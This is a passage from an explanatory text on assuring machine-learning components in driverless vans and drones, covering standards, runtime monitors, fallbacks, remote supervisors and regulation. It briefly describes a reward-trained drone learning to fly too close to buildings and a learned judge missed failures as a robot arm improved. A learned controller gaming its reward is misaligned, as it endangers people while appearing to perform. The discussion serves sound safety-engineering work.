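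Engineers then test the complete system. Borg and colleagues chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 combinations of distance, speed, direction and appearance, so that every pair of values occurred at least once. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 but hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres ahead, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before the impact. Both collisions counted as passes because the tests required only that SMIRK start to brake.

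This is reasonable evidence about the detector, which worked correctly, but relying on it to judge the vehicle's safety would be dangerous. AMLAS covers the component, and a developer needs SACE or a similar method to show that the whole vehicle is safe.

### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach *learning assurance*, meaning planned work to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected" and that the component meets its requirements and handles new inputs.

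Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and tests of each level going up the other. EASA adds a second V for the learned component, which makes a W. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the added part as covering data management, model training and model validation. The developer must document the route from raw data to the installed model, measure performance on independent data, and show that converting the model for the aircraft doesn't degrade it. One objective, LM-04, requires numerical generalisation bounds. EASA's research project MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) investigated practical ways to establish these bounds, judge whether data are complete and representative, and test robustness.

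EASA's framework is still partly a proposal:

- **NPA 2025-07**, a notice of proposed amendment from November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to EASA, it responds to the European Union's AI Act and could later extend to further areas of aviation.
- **Proposed Issue 03** of EASA's concept paper on AI followed on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) explains that it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules or logic) and "advanced automation", in which the person may be remote or absent.

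The extension to advanced automation matters most for unmanned aircraft. EASA (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, describes four levels of AI, from level 0 (automated information processing with no link to decisions) to level 3 (advanced automation). These levels describe the human role and are separate from the assurance levels A to E.

A program trained by reinforcement learning needs different evidence from a pedestrian detector because there may be no labelled data to inspect. Engineers instead have to justify the reward and, often, the simulator in which the program learned. A drone that earns points for fast deliveries may learn to fly too close to buildings if the reward doesn't penalise it enough for doing so.

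### ED-324 and the FAA

ED-324/ARP6983, the standard that followed the industry's statement of concerns, is meant to give developers one agreed process. The August 2025 draft from SAE International and EUROCAE covers both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. It applies only to supervised models that stay fixed once in use, and excludes functions that need assurance level A or B. The first ballot on an earlier draft produced about 1,800 comments, and at that point the committee hoped to publish in June 2026.

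It missed that date. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. Until the standard is published and regulators recognise it, developers can use the draft as guidance but can't claim compliance with a finished standard.

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects first. Its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning acknowledges that assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". But its 2024 roadmap keeps the existing approval process and adds new methods only where the old ones are clearly inadequate. The roadmap also begins with "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, rather than "learning" ones, which continue to change.

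Collins Aerospace, which makes the network that suggests cruising altitudes, submitted a paper to the FAA on the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed what evidence would satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved "issue paper". The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can compare its suggestions with known answers. They can't check a pedestrian detector this way, which limits how much of this precedent the van's developer could reuse.

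This approach produces practical experience quickly, but each agreement covers a particular case, so the next applicant may have to negotiate again. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research from 2021 to 2024, still finds uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence and recommends new standards for AI.

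### Does a careful process show that the detector works?

Graydon and Holloway criticise DO-178C for checking the process instead of measuring the software's behaviour, and their criticism applies even more strongly to learned components. A team could document every image, train its labellers well and record every decision, and still produce a network that misses children in costumes. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, found no agreement in industry on which methods are sufficient to evaluate a learned component. They add that experts often have to judge what level of residual risk a safety case has established.

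ED-324 partly addresses the complaint. Its committee calls the approach "performance-based" and treats safety in machine learning as meeting performance thresholds with acceptable errors. Testing against those thresholds measures behaviour, but only as well as the test data represent real use.

Excluding levels A and B is sensible while engineers have little experience with learned components in service. They can learn from a mistake in a low-level function, but a mistake in a level A function could destroy an aircraft. However, the rule depends on how severe a failure would be, regardless of how good the evidence is. A collision avoidance network that engineers have checked at every grid point may fall outside the standard, while a network with much weaker evidence qualifies because its failures would be less severe. A better rule might admit small networks to the higher levels if engineers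 can compare them exhaustively with a complete specification. It would still exclude the van's detector, since a missed pedestrian can be fatal and no complete specification exists.

Process evidence is most useful for deciding whether to believe a test. Suppose the van's developer reports that the detector detected all 30,000 people in a test. The result means little if the developer had already tuned the network on those people, if labellers overlooked the hardest ones, or if the van runs a later version of the network. Only good records can rule out these problems. An assessor should therefore use the process records to judge whether the test was sound before using its result to estimate how often the detector misses people.

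## Adding monitors and fallbacks that limit the learned component

No practical test or proof can show that the van's detector will notice everyone it should. The developer can make safety depend less on the detector by adding a *runtime monitor*, a separate function that checks the detector's outputs during operation and can override them. When a check fails, the van switches to a *fallback*, a simpler behaviour such as a controlled stop. If the monitor and fallback are simple enough, engineers can specify, trace and test them in the conventional way.

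### Propose, check and switch

In the van, this cycle might run ten times a second:

1. **Propose.** The learned planner proposes a path and speed for the next few seconds.
2. **Check.** The monitor calculates whether the van could still stop before reaching any object in that path.
3. **Switch.** If it could, a switch passes the proposal on to the steering and brakes. If it couldn't, the switch selects the fallback.
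4. **Fall back.** Conventional code brakes the van to a stop in its lane.

The check has to raise an alarm early enough for the fallback to work. At 10 metres per second the van needs 15 metres to stop, so an alarm 12 metres from an obstacle comes too late.

In the *simplex architecture*, a simple controller that engineers trust protects the system from a more capable one that they trust less. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in their paper *ASTM F3269*, trace this design to a 1998 paper that gave it its name. The standards body ASTM has since written a standard for aircraft, mainly with drones in mind. That standard, F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents "run-time assurance" as an alternative to assuring a complex function during its design. A developer could then use a neural network, or a car component whose source code is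 unavailable, without producing the records that DO-178C would otherwise require.

The strict requirements then apply to the parts around the network. If the network's task calls for assurance level A, the monitor, the switch and the fallback must all meet level A. An "input manager" must also check any untrusted data before the monitor uses them. Designers have to decide when the network may take control again, because switching back and forth several times a second can be dangerous.

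### What a monitor can check

Bloomfield and colleagues describe three kinds of monitor, which they call guards:

| Guard | What it checks | Example for the van |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether conditions suit the learned component | A rain sensor reads more than 2.5 millimetres per hour |
| Health | Whether the component is working normally | A detection disappears when the image changes slightly |
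| Behaviour | Whether the output stays within set limits | The planned speed beside parked vehicles exceeds 7.5 metres per second |

They advise against using machine learning in the guards, because a learned guard would need the same hard-to-obtain evidence as the component it checks. Equipment checks can be very simple. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a sensor that should report 20 times a second. If it reports only 10 times, it has probably malfunctioned. Wrong readings that arrive on time are harder to catch.

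**Following distance.** Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that a behaviour guard can enforce. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. RSS defines a safe distance from other road users, treats anything closer as a dangerous situation, and prescribes a "proper response", such as braking. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the formula for following another vehicle:

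d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the vehicle behind and u the speed of the one in front. The formula assumes a worst case in which the vehicle behind accelerates at a for its whole response time ρ and then brakes only at b, while the one in front brakes as hard as it can, at B. If both travel at 10 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the vehicle behind must stay at least 5 + 0.25 + 12.1 − 6.25 = 11.1 metres back.

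The result depends on those assumptions. If the car in front can brake at 10 metres per second squared, the van needs 12.35 metres, so a van that keeps 11.1 metres away could hit it. Very cautious assumed values produce long gaps that other drivers will fill. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the choice of values to discussion with regulators.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies RSS for two cars in one lane, travelling in the same direction or towards each other. Such a proof covers the rules but assumes the measured distances and speeds are correct. RSS is also designed to ensure that a vehicle never *causes* a crash, whereas the van's target counts every serious-injury crash, whoever is at fault. Obeying RSS therefore supports only part of the claim.

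A **geofence** is a boundary on a map that a vehicle must not cross. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone that flies over unpopulated land and ends its flight if it crosses the fence, so that it never reaches a populated area. The fence must allow for the distance the drone travels after crossing it. Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres per second, 100 metres up, and takes one second to detect the crossing and release a parachute. It travels 15 metres in that second, then falls at 5 metres per second for 20 seconds while an 8 metre-per-second wind carries it another 160 metres. With 5 metres for position error, the fence must stand at least 15 + 160 + 5 = 180 metres from the nearest houses.

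### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

*Out-of-distribution detection* is meant to flag inputs, such as camera images, that are unlike anything in the training data, which distance rules and geofences can't do. It usually calculates a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes inputs outside the operational design domain from gaps inside it. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the domain, while a rare European sign lies inside it, but the network may not have learned the rare sign because few training images show it. A check on location or weather could catch some inputs from outside the domain, but not the rare European sign.

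Researchers often set a detector to accept 95% of familiar inputs and then measure what share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines this measure. On a standard test that uses small photographs, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that three established methods accepted, on average, 32%, 34% and 64% of unfamiliar images. At this setting, a detector also rejects 5% of familiar images, so a van processing ten images a second would have a false alarm about every two seconds.

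The developer could wait for several alarms in a row, but at 7.5 metres per second each extra image uses up 0.75 metres of stopping distance. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which compares detectors for learned controllers, likewise concludes that a developer must decide whether to prioritise few false alarms, a short delay or good overall ranking of inputs.

An input's familiarity isn't a reliable guide to its safety. SMIRK's anomaly detector made the system miss a construction worker whom its network had found. The van's network could also miss someone in an ordinary-looking image, and an anomaly detector might not flag the image.

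### How the burden of proof moves

Suppose the van's planner proposes something dangerous once in 10,000 miles, and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of these proposals. If every missed proposal seriously injures somebody, the crash rate is:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 per 10 million miles

The van just meets its target, with nothing left over for crashes that other drivers cause. The developer now has two modest claims to support instead of one extreme claim:

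| Claim | Evidence for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| The planner makes at most one dangerous proposal per 10,000 miles | No more than 4 in 100,000 miles, which 50 vans drive in 25 days |
| The monitor misses at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous proposals | About 3,000 independent trials without a miss, by the test-length formula |

If each claim has 95% confidence, the developer can be at least 90% confident that both hold. This approach takes far less time than 25 years of road testing, mostly because the monitor's trials are created artificially. At one dangerous proposal per 10,000 miles, the van would need 30 million miles to produce 3,000 naturally, the same distance as the road test. The developer must therefore explain in the safety case why the artificial proposals resemble those the planner actually makes.

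The developer can count the planner's dangerous proposals by running it in "shadow mode", where it plans but doesn't control the van. Herd and colleagues also suggest running learned components inside safety limits, so that their mistakes provide evidence without causing harm. Either way, somebody must recognise the mistakes, so the count will omit a proposal to drive through a pedestrian whom no sensor or reviewer noticed.

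The fallback needs evidence as well. If it fails 1 in 1,000 times when the monitor calls on it, the van's crash rate doubles.

### When the planner and monitor fail together

Multiplying the two rates assumes that the monitor is no more likely to miss a dangerous proposal than it was in the trials. Suppose 1% of dangerous proposals come from a sensor fault that blinds the monitor too. The share it misses is then:

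0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.011

This gives one crash every 910,000 miles, about 11 times the target rate. Even if the monitor caught every dangerous proposal not caused by the shared fault, that fault would have to cause fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous proposals to meet the target. The 3,000 trials might not reveal the problem. If engineers feed dangerous proposals into the monitor while its sensors work normally, the monitor can pass every trial and still fail on the road whenever the fault occurs.

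A monitor and the learned component it checks can fail together for the same reason, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend giving the monitor a different type of input and running it on a separate computer. These measures help, but cameras and lidar can both perform poorly in heavy spray, and two navigation systems may rely on the same satellites. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving could support a limit of one fatality per billion hours, provided that independent sensing systems detect each object. Their estimate therefore depends on evidence that the systems are independent.

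A monitor may also depend on the perception it is meant to check. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, describe a self-parking car with an emergency brake. The brake acts when the car's learned object detector reports an obstacle nearby, so it won't act if the detector misses a pedestrian. They propose using the current weather and light to calculate how far to trust the detector. This could make the car more cautious in fog, but it wouldn't reveal a pedestrian the detector misses on a clear day.

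A better monitor would use radar or lidar to detect any solid object in the van's path, without having to recognise it. That is enough for the 15-metre braking rule. But to slow down for somebody who is still on the pavement, the van has to tell people from lamp posts, and no simple monitor can do that.

There is one way to combine the two parts without assuming that they fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex channel paired with one so simple that it may be "perfect", meaning that it never fails. If the simple channel is perfect, the system is safe. If it isn't, the assessor assumes the worst, that it fails every time the complex one does. The probability of system failure is therefore at most:

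(failure probability of the complex channel) × (probability that the simple channel is imperfect)

If the learned component proposes a dangerous action once every 10,000 miles, an assessor who is 99.9% sure that the monitor is perfect will again estimate one crash per 10 million miles. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the method to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which can fail, but only extremely rarely.

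This calculation suits a few lines of braking code better than a whole monitor. For the monitor to be perfect, the sensors that measure distances for the code would also have to be perfect, and nobody could be 99.9% sure that a radar will never miss a pedestrian.

### False alarms that cause harm

A monitor that stopped the van whenever there was any doubt would miss very little, but sudden stops are dangerous too. If it braked hard for no reason once every 1,000 miles, and 1 in 1,000 of those stops led to another vehicle hitting the van and seriously injuring somebody, needless stops alone would cause one such crash per million miles, ten times what the target allows.

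To keep such crashes to a tenth of the target, the monitor can cause at most one needless hard stop per 100,000 miles. At an average of 10 miles per hour and ten checks a second, that is one false alarm in 360 million checks. A gentler fallback would allow more false alarms, but it would also take longer to stop the van when the danger was real.

Ordinary objects often cause false alarms. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows earlier lidar methods marking tree trunks in a forest as unfamiliar. Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 100 checks is 63%. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) addresses this with a monitor that accumulates evidence over a whole run to test whether a learned mathematical condition for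 safety still holds. The paper proves a limit on the chance of any false alarm during the run when the condition is valid, but no limit on how many real dangers the monitor misses.

### Situations with no safe stop

A driverless van can usually fall back to stopping in its lane, though not on a railway crossing. Choosing a fallback is harder for a drone over a crowd, because landing, releasing a parachute and cutting the motors could all injure people below.

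Nagarajan and colleagues explain that F3269 requires *coverage*, meaning that every condition in which the complex function operates needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the developer must add it or forbid operation in that condition. If coverage is missing over a crowd, the simplest solution is to route the drone around it.

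If the aircraft has to cross a square 200 metres wide at 10 metres per second, it spends 20 seconds above people. The fallback must then be to keep flying to the far side, which requires a conventional autopilot, enough battery, and motors that can tolerate a failure. All of these need evidence to the assurance level of the function they protect, so this fallback is much more expensive than a parachute over farmland.

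A vehicle that loses every sensor also has few good options. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) suggests an "eyes closed" strategy of slowing down and stopping. From 10 metres per second, the van would travel 15 metres before it stopped. That is acceptable only if the road was clear for at least that distance when the sensors failed, and the van still could not respond to anyone who stepped out.

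### What recent tests have measured

Published results fall far short of the van's required miss rate of 1 in 1,000. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested monitors for a vision system that helps aircraft land. It measured the hazard that remains with a monitor in place and the "availability cost", or useful performance lost, as Guerin (2022) proposed in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. Checking operating conditions and flagging unfamiliar images together reduced the hazard by a little over a third, from 0.202 to 0.127, at an availability cost of 0.275. Adding more monitors increased the availability cost.

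Results for road driving are weaker still. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) examines a driving model that explains its reasoning in words, and proposes checking whether the model's planned path matches its explanation. The existing safety monitors used for comparison flagged between 0 and 4 of the 9 unsafe paths. With so few cases, even the best result, 4 of 9, is compatible with a true detection rate from about 14% to 79%. But a monitor that missed only 1 in 1,000 unsafe paths would almost never miss 5 of 9.

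A monitor can also work exactly as designed and ignore the fault that matters. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty orders, such as to skip a checkpoint or enter a restricted area, and ran each monitor 108 times:

| Monitor | Runs in which it detected the fault | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% |
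| Simplex monitor for collisions and other driving dangers | 0% | 44% |
| Monitor that checks whether the car is breaking a mission rule now | 41% | 44% |
| Monitor that predicts whether an order will break a rule | 59% | 73% |

The simplex monitor detected nothing because the faulty orders didn't make a collision likely. The monitor that checked only the present detected many faults but saved no more missions, because it often intervened too late. Even with the predictive monitor, the car entered a restricted area in 15% of runs, compared with 31% without a monitor. A developer should therefore test whether the fallback prevents harm as well as whether the monitor raises an alarm.

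A monitor's miss rate can change when the learned component improves. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to place cubes on a tray while an unchanged AI model judged its success. The arm's success rate rose from 66.8% to 97.0%. The share of attempts in which the judge accepted a cube still hovering above the tray fell from 5.0% to 0.9%. But these cases rose from about 15% to 30% of all failures, because the remaining gaps between cube and tray were more often hidden behind the tray's rim.

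The robot still became more reliable overall, but the van might not. Suppose a new planner makes dangerous proposals a tenth as often, once in 100,000 miles, but the remaining ones are harder to recognise and the monitor misses 1 in 50. The van would then crash once per 5 million miles, twice its target rate. ASTM lists easier upgrades of the complex function as a benefit of F3269, but that benefit is safe to claim only if the monitor's miss rate does not rise for the new version's mistakes.

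### The remote human as a fallback

F3269 allows a person to serve as the fallback, and developers of driverless cars also rely on people. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven American companies it covers use remote assistants, who generally answer questions or approve plans rather than steer. None of the companies would disclose how often the assistants intervene, and no federal standard governs the assistants' work.

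If the van's safety case relies on a remote supervisor to intervene, the developer must also provide evidence that the supervisor will notice the problem, have time to respond and give the right answer.

The companies that gave figures reported average one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds between the van and its remote supervisor, with worst cases of up to 500 milliseconds. If the delay is 250 milliseconds each way and the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to react, the van travels 20 metres at full speed before the supervisor's command arrives. That is further than its own software needs to stop it completely. A remote supervisor therefore can't protect somebody who steps out 10 metres ahead, and should be a fallback only for problems that can wait until the van has stopped.

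*Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning* (McCloskey, Allsopp and Carter, 2019) identifies loss of awareness at handover as a significant risk, which fatigue, falling vigilance and distraction make worse. The operator also needs to understand accurately how the system behaves. A supervisor who has seen 500 correct stops may approve the next request without looking closely. A remote supervisor relies on cameras and messages, and cannot feel an aircraft roll as a safety pilot in the cockpit can.

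A remote supervisor's average workload is a poor guide to what happens when many vehicles need help for the same reason. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo told the senator it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Suppose one supervisor looks after 50 vans, each van asks for help every two hours, and each answer takes a minute. The supervisor is busy for an average of 25 minutes an hour. But if a power cut switches off the town's traffic lights and all 50 vans ask at once, the last one waits 49 minutes.

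A remote human who serves as a fallback can give a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, describes a January incident in Austin, Texas, in which a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading children. The car asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The investigators have not yet determined the cause.

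Here the automated system had stopped safely, and the human fallback removed that protection. The companies had assured the senator's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but according to the report, this incident casts doubt on that assurance. In the van, the monitor should check a supervisor's orders as well as the planner's, using sensors that cover the area beside the wheels, where a child could crouch out of the camera's view.

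The developer can measure a supervisor's reliability by mixing staged requests with real ones. Some staged requests should present rare dangers, and some should arrive at the end of long shifts or when many vans call at once. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 would again take about 3,000 answers without a mistake, and the result would apply only to similarly trained staff with the same screens and workload.

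Several companies told the senator's office that their vehicles move to a safe state, typically at the roadside, if they can't reach an assistant in time. The van needs the same ability, so a remote supervisor can supplement but not replace its automatic fallback.

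## Having the case assessed and approved

The people who wrote the van's safety case want it to succeed, so someone else has to examine it before the van delivers parcels without a safety driver. In many countries a government authority decides whether to approve the case, often relying on a private testing organisation for the detailed work.

### What an assessor does

Suppose the safety case contains 400 claims. An assessor might work through it in six steps:

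1. **Clarify the claims.** "The detector complies with ISO/PAS 8800" means little until the assessor knows which version of the detector it covers and which parts of the guidance. IET's *Assessment of safety related compliance claims (SRCC)*, guidance from a British engineering institution, treats this as a separate task from examining the evidence.
2. **Choose which claims to trace.** The assessor takes every claim that could make the van unsafe on its own, such as the detection claim, and a random sample of the rest.
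3. **Trace them to raw evidence.** This means going from the safety case to the test report, and from there to the recordings, the labels and the exact software version.
4. **Look for defeaters.** The assessor asks what would make each claim false, then searches fault logs, complaints and published research for signs of it.
5. **Rerun some tests.** The assessor repeats a few exactly and varies others in ways the developer couldn't predict.
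6. **Audit the organisation.** The assessor picks some past faults and follows each from the first report to the correction. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) separates whether a developer has specified a process from whether it has applied it.

The random sample in step 2 is a good way to detect widespread carelessness. If 20 of the 400 claims have a serious flaw, a sample of 55 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one claim is flawed, the chance falls to 14%. The assessor must therefore check the most important claims whether or not the sample includes them.

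Tracing can overturn a result that looks conclusive. Suppose the developer reports that the detector found all 30,000 people in its test. The assessor asks new labellers to check a random tenth of the recordings, and they find 12 people whom the original labels omit, 4 of whom the detector also missed. That suggests the detector missed about 40 people in the whole test, when the requirement allows 3. Even allowing for the small sample, the total is probably at least 11.

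If each claim takes two days to trace, one person needs about five months to trace the sample of 55. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six reviewers spent about four person-months on a safety case for an AI model, with no vehicle or test track to inspect. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns, which makes reviewers less likely to sway one another. They then checked the case's scope and logic, weighed the evidence and searched for counterclaims.

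*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports the criticism that safety cases give a false sense of assurance because adequate ones are very hard to write and review. An assessor who has two weeks for the van's 400 claims can check little more than whether the documents exist. The industry consortium AVSC (2025) has published a best practice meant to make assessments of driverless vehicles structured and repeatable. A regulator could test repeatability by giving the same safety case to two teams and comparing the flaws they find.

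### Independence, access and payment

An independent assessor had no part in designing the vehicle and loses nothing by rejecting it. This independence is hard to achieve because the developer usually pays for the assessment. If the developer also chooses the assessor, an assessor known for rejecting vehicles may get less work. It is safer for the regulator to choose the assessor and for the developer to pay a fixed fee in advance, whatever the result.

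In November, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had spent several months auditing its safety case and remote assistance programmes. Two months later, a remote assistant gave the wrong answer in the school bus incident in Austin. The audit may still have been careful, because an auditor can confirm that a company trains its assistants and reviews their work without measuring how often they are wrong.

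The assessor also needs the raw recordings, the simulator and the fault logs, but a developer may not own all of these. In October, Britain and its vehicle approval agency considered whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the vehicle, as they do with tyres and lamps. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of their paper, separate approval would avoid repeating the assessment for every vehicle type, but a supplier might withhold information and legal responsibility could become unclear. If the van's developer buys its driving system, the purchase contract should give the assessor access to the supplier's evidence.

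### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum voted for two sets of rules with largely the same technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how they differ in legal force. Regulation 185 binds the countries that apply it, and each accepts the others' approvals. These countries are likely to include the European Union's members, Japan and South Korea. The companion global technical regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each member decides whether to put it into national law.

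Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had reported in June that the wait would be one month.

Both sets of rules have four main parts:

| Part | What the manufacturer must do | What it could mean for the van |
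|---|---|---|
| Safety management | Run an audited system covering development, production and use | Safety engineers can stop a software release, and the records show when they did |
| Safety case | Argue from evidence that no unreasonable risk remains | The claims about slowing down, detection and braking |
| Testing | Combine simulation, track tests and real roads | Simulated step-outs, braking tests with dummies, and drives with a safety driver |
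| Reporting | Monitor vehicles in service, report important events and store driving data | The van keeps a record of what its software registered before a crash |

The law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft technical regulation, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, points out that the regulation's performance requirements are qualitative. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The draft contains no crash rate and doesn't require any particular technology.

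An older UN regulation, on automated lane keeping, shows why approval relies on argument. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) contrasts two of the regulation's requirements. One sets a following distance, so a tester can measure the gap in each test and record a pass or a fail. The other forbids any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. No list of tests can show that a vehicle meets this second requirement, so the manufacturer has to give a convincing argument with quantified evidence that the authority can check. A single set of tests would also have to suit vehicles as different as a motorway car and a van that never exceeds 36 km/h.

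This flexibility leaves assessors a lot to decide. In a paper for the October meeting, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no assessment instructions, and assessment instructions that match no requirement. Japan asked for work on end-to-end systems, where one model does all the driving, because it is hard to see how they reach decisions or to reproduce their mistakes. Final drafts of amendments may not be ready until January 2029.

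The forum may not adopt the guidance for assessors until March 2027, about two months after the regulation is due to take effect (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). Britain proposed wording that would let manufacturers explain how they apply the standard of a competent and careful driver (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). Some could compare the vehicle with a model of such a driver and others could describe good driving behaviour, so two vans might be approved against different benchmarks.

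When authorities accept one another's approvals, the differences between them matter more. Suppose an authority has an 80% chance of spotting a serious flaw in a safety case. If a developer can take a rejected case to two more equally skilled authorities, and each assesses it afresh, the chance that at least one of the three approves it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Authorities can reduce this risk by sharing their reasons for each refusal. Countries that accept an approval may be unable to check it themselves. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) records a British explanation that the draft's provision on the competence of authorities applies only to those that grant approvals.

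### The United States, Britain and China

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no federal official approves a vehicle before sale. The standards cover matters such as brakes and crash protection, but not how an automated vehicle should drive. An automated van with ordinary controls could therefore meet them all without anyone in the federal government reading its safety case, although some states require permits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can act afterwards if it finds a defect.

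NHTSA wants to add rules on how autonomous vehicles drive. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), a Bloomberg report from July, describes plans for "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. The agency would seek comments first and aims to finish before the presidential term ends in January 2029. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants standards under which a manufacturer "can know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements".

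That is almost the opposite of the UN approach, partly because American law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* invited views on how the UN draft might relate to future domestic action, but Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't copy the text into its own regulations. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

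Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Britain will require a vehicle that has passed ordinary technical approval to also get the government's authorisation as self-driving, and a named company must take responsibility for how it drives. The delivery van would also need a licensed operator, because nobody on board could take over. The government has aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, but the safety principles that authorisation depends on were still a draft in late November. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* expects Britain to align its technical rules with the UN's.

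The European Union already has type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). China has moved faster than the UN's timetable for amendments. On 30 July it published a mandatory national standard, which GlobalAutoRegs reports will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told the UN working group in January that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions.

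### One drone flight under SORA

Drone regulators in Europe and elsewhere let an operator provide less evidence if it restricts the flight. They use SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. Version 2.5, from 2024, classifies the risk to people on the ground and the risk to people in other aircraft, then uses both to set the required level of assurance.

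Suppose a drone 2.5 metres across carries blood samples between laboratories on opposite edges of a town. It flies at up to 30 metres per second, 100 metres above the ground, and its operator can't see it. The direct route crosses the town:

1. **Ground risk.** A table combines the drone's size and speed with the number of people below. For a town with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, the class is 6.
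2. **Protection for people below.** A parachute with moderately strong evidence behind it lowers the class to 5.
3. **Air risk.** The scale runs from a, where other aircraft are very unlikely, to d. Low flight over a town, in airspace without air traffic control, is class c. The operator must have a correspondingly reliable way to avoid other aircraft.
4. **Assurance.** Ground class 5 and air class c give level IV on a scale from I to VI. This level determines how strong the evidence must be for the drone's design, the crew's training, maintenance and other matters.

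The operator could instead fly around the town over farmland:

| | Over the town | Over farmland |
|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | Up to 5,000 | Up to 50 |
| Ground risk, before and after adding the parachute | 6, then 5 | 4, then 3 |
| Air risk | c | b |
| Assurance level | IV | II |
| Target rate for losing control | Once per 10,000 hours | Once per 100 hours |
| Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | 30,000 | 300 |

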